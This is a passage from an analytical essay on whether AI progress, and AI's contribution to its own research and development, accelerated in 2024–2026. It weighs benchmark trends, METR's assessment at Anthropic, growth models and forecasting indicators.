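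METR's time horizons cannot establish whether AI progress has recently accelerated, because the models that would show a recent change are near the limit of what its tasks can measure. The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point.

One study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), does report a second break. It tested how well 20 models design experiments on eight AI research tasks, while a fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, compares each model with the best attempt by a human expert. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. The 95% intervals for the two rates do not overlap, and the analysis accounts for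 the fact that the date of the break was found by searching.

But Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final result, ignoring the time taken. On that measure, the same runs show no significant break, and performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two results are compatible because research has diminishing returns. Suppose doubling the computing time improves an expert's result by only 10%. A model that matches the improved result in the original time is then twice as efficient, but its result is only 10% better. So as models approach and pass the expert's level, small gains in quality can turn into large savings of time.

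The ECI shows nothing unusual in December 2025 either. GPT-5.2 Pro set the record that month at 155.1, almost exactly on Epoch's trend line, and growth afterwards stayed close to 15 points a year. The TasteVal break could be a real change in one important skill, but eight tasks are too few to outweigh an index built from dozens of benchmarks.

According to Globaia, a website that follows AI, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The evidence included a trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which included unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Public scores up to September cannot confirm or rule out a recent change that appears only in unreleased models.

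### Reasoning models as the likely cause

The arrival of reasoning models is the obvious possible cause of the change in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The models also use more computing power when they answer. Every model that set an overall ECI record from September 2024 onwards was a reasoning model.

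The dates don't seem to match, since Epoch's bend comes five months before the first reasoning model, and even its 90% interval ends before September 2024. The difference arises because Epoch required its two lines to meet, so the fit could not represent a sudden jump. In Epoch's later analysis, which used separate lines, the reasoning line starts on 12 September 2024 at 137.3, which is 4.7 points above the older line. Extended backwards, it crosses the older line in early February. A method that allows only a bend would therefore show a September jump followed by faster growth as an acceleration that began months earlier.

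The 4.7-point jump was small, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate of about 6 points a year. AI Impacts requires ten years of progress for a substantial discontinuity. Most of the later gain came from the steeper trend. After two years at 14 points a year instead of 6, the record was 16 points higher than the older rate would have made it, in addition to the jump.

Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because models without it also improved quickly. Their best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Epoch notes that developers made several related changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. We cannot use timing to separate the effects of these changes, just as we could not use it to separate the effects of the railway and the telegraph.

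If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, progress may have sped up in fewer areas than the headline figures suggest. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Epoch's three accelerating measures focus heavily on those subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. Horizons for self-driving grew far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

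The faster growth could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing power used for training. While that share is small, developers can increase it much faster than they can increase their total computing budget, but they can do that only once. The ECI record had shown no sign of such a slowdown by September 2026.

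## Whether AI is speeding up its own development, 2025 to 2026

A telegraph cable could give inventors a one-time increase in productivity. In the growth model, it raised δ, and the extra growth faded as ideas became harder to find. AI can also raise δ, but unlike a cable, it can do research itself. A company can use a better model to work on the next one, so the supply of research labour can grow along with AI.

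Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. In a July 2026 note, two METR researchers point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Feedback in the weakest sense could double the rate of progress and then raise it no further. For the rate to keep rising on its own, the feedback would have to meet a stricter condition.

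### The condition for growth that keeps rising

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour L is then proportional to A, so we can replace it with kA, where k is a constant:

growth rate = δ · (kA)^λ / A^β = δ · k^λ · A^(λ − β)

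If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises, even with no extra people or chips. If λ equals β, growth is constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A makes growth about 15% faster, but if β is 1, each doubling makes it about 24% slower.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple illustration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers. The table compares two assumptions about how many papers each later doubling takes.

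| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple each time | Months taken | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. But when the number of papers rises by only half with each doubling of efficiency, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but real software would reach physical limits first.

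The ratio of λ to β is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Growth keeps rising if the ratio is above 1. Eth and Davidson use estimates that Epoch AI made by comparing gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in each field. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For chess programs it is 0.8, and for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem it is 3.5. With λ at 1, Jones's values of β would give a ratio of about a third for the American economy and 5 for computer chips.

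Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, because the historical estimates leave out gains such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

Growth could also be very fast for a while even if the condition isn't met. If the ratio were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35% longer, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

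### Experiments need chips too

The main objection is that AI systems doing research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Epoch AI's estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so part of the progress Epoch AI attributes to people may have come from the added computing power.

Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling only one of them raises effort by a factor of 1.4. If AI doubles the labour but the number of experiments can't grow, the condition for growth to speed up becomes λ/2 > β. A λ/β ratio of 1.4 would in effect fall to 0.7, below the required 1, and growth would slow down. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than this assumes, the fixed number of experiments would limit growth even more.

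Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If the number of experiments grew in proportion to A, the full ratio would apply again. Their argument holds as long as researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which is sometimes possible. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

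But an improvement that helps a small model may not help a large one, and vice versa. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that software has improved faster for large models than for small ones. If the best new ideas help only at a larger scale, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could discover many improvements they cannot use. Economists have tried to estimate how well research labour can replace experiments at AI companies, but the results were inconclusive.

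The time needed to train each new model could also slow the loop. If each cycle takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year, however clever the AI researchers are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this "generation time" central to its mathematics and concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

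### Progress that money can buy

AI companies are also spending much more on chips and staff, so progress can speed up even if AI isn't contributing to its own development. Cunningham and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly where progress comes from. Developers have multiplied the computing power used to train notable models by four to five each year since 2010. By one estimate, software improvements cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. Doubling either computing power or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI.

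| Source of progress | Growth per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5 times | 9.8 |
| More efficient software | 3 times | 7.1 |
| Both together | 13.5 times | 16.9 |

The total is slightly above the 14 to 15 points a year that the best models have gained since 2024. This comparison is only a rough check, because companies have published little about training since then and other estimates of software progress reach tenfold a year.

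Suppose a company multiplied its training compute by 10 each year instead of 4.5. The total would rise to about 22 points, a 31% faster pace, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. Anyone looking only at the company's benchmark scores could mistake this for AI speeding up its own development.

Spending can also speed up software progress. Between 2023 and 2025, staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by two to three times a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3 times. Cunningham and colleagues combine such inputs into one measure of research effort, weighting each by its share of spending. They assume this effort has roughly tripled each year. If it started to grow fivefold a year, software would probably improve faster even if research productivity stayed the same.

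AI feedback is the part of a speed-up that these inputs don't explain. It is hard to calculate because AI labour now uses research computing too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. To estimate the feedback, we would need to know how much research OpenAI would have produced if it had used the same computing power to run older models or experiments instead.

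Better models also earn more money, which companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate economic loop and expect it to be slower than the research loop.

### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times faster research

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in an AI research project and AI makes coding ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of the original time. Research then goes 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

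This is the Amdahl's law calculation used earlier for time spent waiting for letters. The table shows how the result depends on the share of research that AI speeds up.

| Share of research time affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

If AI speeds up 40% of the work, making that work instant rather than ten times as fast adds very little to the overall speed. Extending the tenfold gain from 40% of the work to 80% more than doubles the overall speed. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more general model in which the gain depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The table assumes that every project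 needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers would gain more if they could switch to projects that are mostly coding.

Anthropic has already met a limit of this kind. As Claude produced more code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI takes over review too, another part of the work will become the slowest.

### What the companies count

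In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece. The rise is probably too large for rating errors to explain all of it. But Claude's share of the work may not match its share of the progress. Based on the table, research would go at most a third faster if Claude leads the routine quarter of the work.

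OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also published a chart of its researchers' use of coding agents. According to Willison (2026), it shows the median researcher's daily spending on them rising from close to zero in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers evidently find the agents useful, but the chart does not show what the spending achieved.

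Anthropic's safety policy includes a measure closer to the question. It sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold as two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than more computing power or other inputs. The definition also excludes short bursts. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

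### More code, but how much more software?

Surveys of researchers and programmers show much larger gains from AI than most measures of finished work do. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates could be.

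In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most.

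Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they measure only activity. He and colleagues found pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases is consistent with the bottleneck formula, which predicts a 30% rise in releases if coding makes up 36% of the work behind each one and becomes 2.8 times as fast.

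At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity there. In the example with coding at 40%, researchers would write only 1.56 times as much code, because they would not need more until the rest of the project caught up. An eightfold rise suggests that either research became much faster or researchers found uses for a lot of extra code.

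Kwa assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. If AI writes three lines where a person would write one, much of the increase disappears. He also notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

A test on a real research problem found much smaller gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% gain. It then let six AI models work on an already highly optimized version, each with up to $10,000 to spend. At the human price, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions.

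*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only low apples. The robot picks many apples on its first visit to an orchard but leaves the high ones for people with ladders. Similarly, an agent would look extremely productive when applied to a program that nobody has optimized. If the agent's abilities did not improve, the gain would be a level effect, like the cable's. AI can keep speeding up its own development only if each new model can find improvements that the previous one could not.

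### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that we need evidence from inside the companies. The best such evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They examined data on models, staffing and the computing used for training, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

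The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's result on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This speed-up therefore comes on top of most of the change that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the rise, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the rise. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for so long. METR thinks such factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

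In the accounting table, training computing would still add 9.8 points a year at its usual growth rate. For the total to rise 1.9 times, from 16.9 points to about 32, software would have to add about 22 points instead of 7. If AI caused 80% of the increase, software would have added about 10 points without it, so AI would have made software progress roughly 2.2 times as fast. In the bottleneck table, making about 60% of research ten times faster gives the same speed-up. These are industry averages, not Anthropic's own figures, but they show that doubling the overall rate takes far more than faster coding.

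The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica reports. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the choice of starting date matters here too. The index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

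Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the results for public models alone would fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The post also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

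Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI, which is the most important step. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A report of rapid progress might attract investors, though one about AI improving itself might also draw regulators' attention.

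Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

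Anthropic said in its share-sale documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already crossed it. That seems possible but is not established, because METR's interval includes speed-ups well below twofold. The threshold also compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR used an average over 19 months.

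### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic, progress need not keep accelerating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he expects it to make progress drastically faster. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues published the best attempt to calculate whether recursive self-improvement could sustain itself. They concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

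They calculate whether each gain in AI capability adds enough research effort to produce the next gain. Raising a model's ECI score by one point through software improvements requires making the software about 15% more efficient. They assume a ratio of λ to β of 1, which means that 15% more research effort would make software 15% more efficient. For each gain to produce the next, a model that scores one point higher must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%.

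To estimate how much models have added, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

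The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This sounds far more sceptical, though much of the difference could come from how much one trusts the engineers. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to smaller gains over the same 16 points.

| Actual gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
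|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 9 times |
| 1.6 times | 3.0% | 5 times |
| 2.2 times | 5.1% | 3 times |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 1.8 times |

Naam's range corresponds to actual gains of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. METR's assessment implies a gain of 2.2 times (third row), so even that assessment does not suggest that the loop was self-sustaining on average. The twelvefold gain from the October polls would barely reach the threshold if it had taken 16 points. But the employees polled were using a model more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain must have taken more than 16 points.

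However, an average over nearly two years hides any recent strengthening. Employees had reported gains half as large only a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If the later model was less than about 4.5 points better, that doubling works out to more than 15% per point. The employees' answers are too unreliable to be strong evidence, but a feedback loop that was weak on average could become self-sustaining at the margin without any sudden change in the longer trend.

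The assumed ratio of 1 matters just as much. If it were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, a gain of 8% per point would be enough, and the fourfold figure would meet that threshold. If it were 0.5, the required gain would be about 31% per point. In their July note on an earlier version of the paper, the two METR researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

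Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. That was a fair reading of the public scores in September, but METR's assessment has weakened it. His other arguments still stand. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes them, along with work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As the example with the papers showed, the loop can continue despite this if AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

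The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He points out that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous mathematical problems within about three years, and thinks AI research resembles mathematics in rewarding persistence and the ability to find many easy gains. The comparison is weakest where research depends on experiments, since a mathematician can check a proof without training a new model. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this and had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles.

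AI might also become much better at the work that improves AI without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow acceleration from a broad one, and think the narrow kind is more likely in the near term, in work that a computer can check, such as making programs faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, so progress that depends on one such improvement would speed up briefly, then slow down until AI could help with something harder.

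## Indicators that separate an acceleration from trend growth

Epoch AI's public index shows steady growth since 2024, while METR's assessment suggests that progress at Anthropic has doubled since October 2025. Disagreements like this are hard to settle afterwards because anyone can choose the starting date, benchmark or company that supports their view. It helps to agree beforehand on the indicators and on what each would show if progress stayed on trend, took a one-time step, or kept speeding up because of AI feedback.

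| Indicator | Trend growth | One-time step | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate, after allowing for a search over dates | None | A jump or brief rise, then the old rate | A rise that lasts and may grow |
| Independently built measures | All at the old rate | Jump at about the same time | Speed up together |
| Progress beyond what spending explains | Steady | One extra gain | Grows year after year |
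| Places that use the technology most | No different | Gain first, then others catch up | Keep pulling ahead |
| Finished results | Grow as before | Rise once | Grow faster, as activity does |
| Rate after use levels off | Unchanged | Back to the old rate | Still rising |

The change in 2024 does not fit neatly into any of these columns, because the growth rate seems to have risen once and then stayed at the new level. A new training method could cause that without AI doing any research. The first two indicators can therefore show that progress has sped up, but evidence for feedback has to come mainly from the other four.

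Agreement between measures is weaker evidence of an acceleration if they share the same weaknesses. Epoch AI compared four measures and found a speed-up in three. Those three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so they may all reflect progress in the same kind of work. The exception, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for these conditions.

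Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is also becoming harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR's second trial with programmers gave an unreliable result. Some programmers refused to work without AI, and others may have stayed away because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once. Historians of the telegraph have a similar problem, because once every town has a line, there are no unconnected towns left for comparison.

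The number of serious software flaws disclosed each month is one measure of finished results. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out. A confirmed flaw is better evidence of useful work than a line of code. But old software contains a limited number of flaws, so disclosures could fall again once AI has found the easy ones.

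In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. He reports that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Anthropic has not released data of similar quality, so we can't tell whether the same is true there.

### Scores for four episodes

The table applies the indicators to three older technologies and to AI. For the older three, a good score would mean a lasting acceleration in invention.

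| Indicator | Penny Post | Telegraph | Internet | AI, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate change survives a search over dates | Unknown | No | Unknown | Probably, in 2024 |
| Independent measures agree | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
| Progress beyond what spending explains | Unknown | Unknown | No sign | Probably at Anthropic, unknown elsewhere |
| Larger gains where people use it most | Probably | Weak evidence | Yes | Unclear |
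| Finished results rise | Patents, but not journal articles | Weak evidence | Some patents | Yes, but less than activity |
| Rate still rising after use levels off | Unknown | No | No | Unknown, because use is still growing |

Several "unknown" entries result from how researchers grouped the data. The Penny Post study compares two whole decades, so it can't date a change. American productivity growth doubled after 1995 and fell back after 2004, but comparing averages for periods chosen after seeing the data doesn't correct for having searched for those dates.

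The evidence that the telegraph, radio and the internet sped up innovation is strongest in comparisons between places and weakest in national totals. For AI, the overall rate has clearly changed, but it is much less clear that it changed most where people used AI most.

### A late step at Anthropic

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, so METR may have measured the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late at Anthropic.

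Epoch AI's published scores fit this description. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The second rate falls to 19 if the period is extended to late July, because Anthropic had released nothing better by then. OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, then by 16.5 points a year up to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026).

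If coding agents caused the rise at Anthropic, we might expect a similar rise at OpenAI, whose researchers also use them heavily. The lack of one favours a late step as the explanation. But much of that heavy use began after February 2026, so it may not have affected models released by April. METR also saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check, and it thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. A late step may have started Anthropic's acceleration, and AI may have prolonged it.

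METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together does not settle the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. After a late step, Anthropic's models would keep improving steadily at the new rate in 2027, whereas strong feedback would raise the rate again.

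### How soon a change would show on the ECI

Suppose the ECI record has been rising by 15 points a year, and we decide in advance to treat anything less than 4 points above that trend as noise. The 4-point threshold is an assumption based on Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the best models of 2026, which extend about 3 points either side of the score. A 95% interval would extend nearly 4.

If growth doubles, the record gains an extra 15 points a year and passes the threshold after about three months (4/15 of a year). If growth rises by 20%, the record gains only 3 extra points a year and takes sixteen months (4/3 of a year) to pass the threshold. The table shows how far above the old trend the record would be.

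| Months since the change | One-time jump of 4 points | Growth 20% faster | Growth doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 24 | 4 | 6 | 30 |

Passing the threshold does not show what kind of change has occurred. Three months after it begins, a doubling of the growth rate is almost indistinguishable from a one-time 4-point jump, and the two take about three more months to differ by 4 points. A 20% speed-up would take 32 months from its start to rise 4 points above the jump.

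These times are too short because we calculated them as if we knew the old slope exactly. A line through the thirteen ECI records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 rises by 14.2 points a year, with a 95% interval of about 12.8 to 15.6, so the true trend could be 1.4 points a year steeper than our estimate. The interval is probably too narrow because it assumes independent errors.

To be safe, the extra growth has to exceed both the noise and this possible error in the slope, which also builds up over time. For a 20% speed-up, with t in years:

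3t = 4 + 1.4t

The correction raises t from sixteen months to 2.5 years, but for a doubling it adds only about ten days. The slope matters most for small speed-ups, because a slightly steeper trend explains much of them but very little of a doubling.

An observer may also have to wait for the next release, since new ECI records came about every seven and a half weeks over that period. The example assumes that we know when the change began. Someone who has to search for the date needs a larger gap, given how often Ho and colleagues found accelerations in artificial data that had none. A public index such as the ECI can reveal a doubling in the pace of AI progress within months, but a 20% speed-up could go undetected in it for years.

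### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) proposed indicators for a much larger change, a singularity, after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, this depends on how easily information can replace other inputs to production.

Suppose the price of computing halves. If companies then buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and the fastest-improving input becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only 20% more, they spend 40% less on it, and inputs that improve slowly limit growth.

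A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarizes six of Nordhaus's empirical tests.

| Measure | What a nearby singularity should do | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Raise it | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Push it towards 100% | Rising, but about a century away |
| Cost of capital goods | Make them very cheap | Falling slowly, except for computers |
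| Capital compared with output | Raise it | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Make it dominant | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth | Raise it | Slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which in the post's interpretation means not before 2100. The tests are useful because nobody can pass them by training a model on a benchmark. But the dates in the second and fifth rows depend on the shares continuing to rise at their current pace, which is a strange assumption when testing for an acceleration.

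If capital's share of income is 40% and rises by half a point a year, it will reach 100% in 120 years. If the yearly rise doubles every decade, it will get there in about 36 years, but the first decade would look the same in both cases.

Nordhaus first presented the tests in a 2015 working paper, and the published article also predates today's AI models. The first test now looks a little different because American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year since 2019, faster than in the fifteen years before the pandemic, though well below the rate of 1995 to 2004. Nordhaus published his data and code, so other economists can repeat the tests with recent figures. The tests would still detect an acceleration late, because a company can double the speed of its research before its products much affect national wages or capital.

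### Forecasters' markers

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses indicators closer to AI research. It prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The group uses it to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

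*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tracks uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

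If the uplift in August was only 1.3, the same calculation gives 30 months. The estimates rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo uses a slower rate than the surveys suggest, partly because of other researchers' judgment. The marker is easy to state in advance but hard to measure, since people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

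The AI Futures Project also uses revenue as a marker, and company accounts give firmer figures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026. He attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold.

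Suppose one company's revenue starts at 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has risen. Anyone using revenue as an indicator should therefore look at each company separately as well as the total.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's November assessment to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers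 without AI.

Because the forecasters had published their probabilities, we know how much the result surprised them. But a surprising result can be wrong, and the 1.7 includes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

### False alarms

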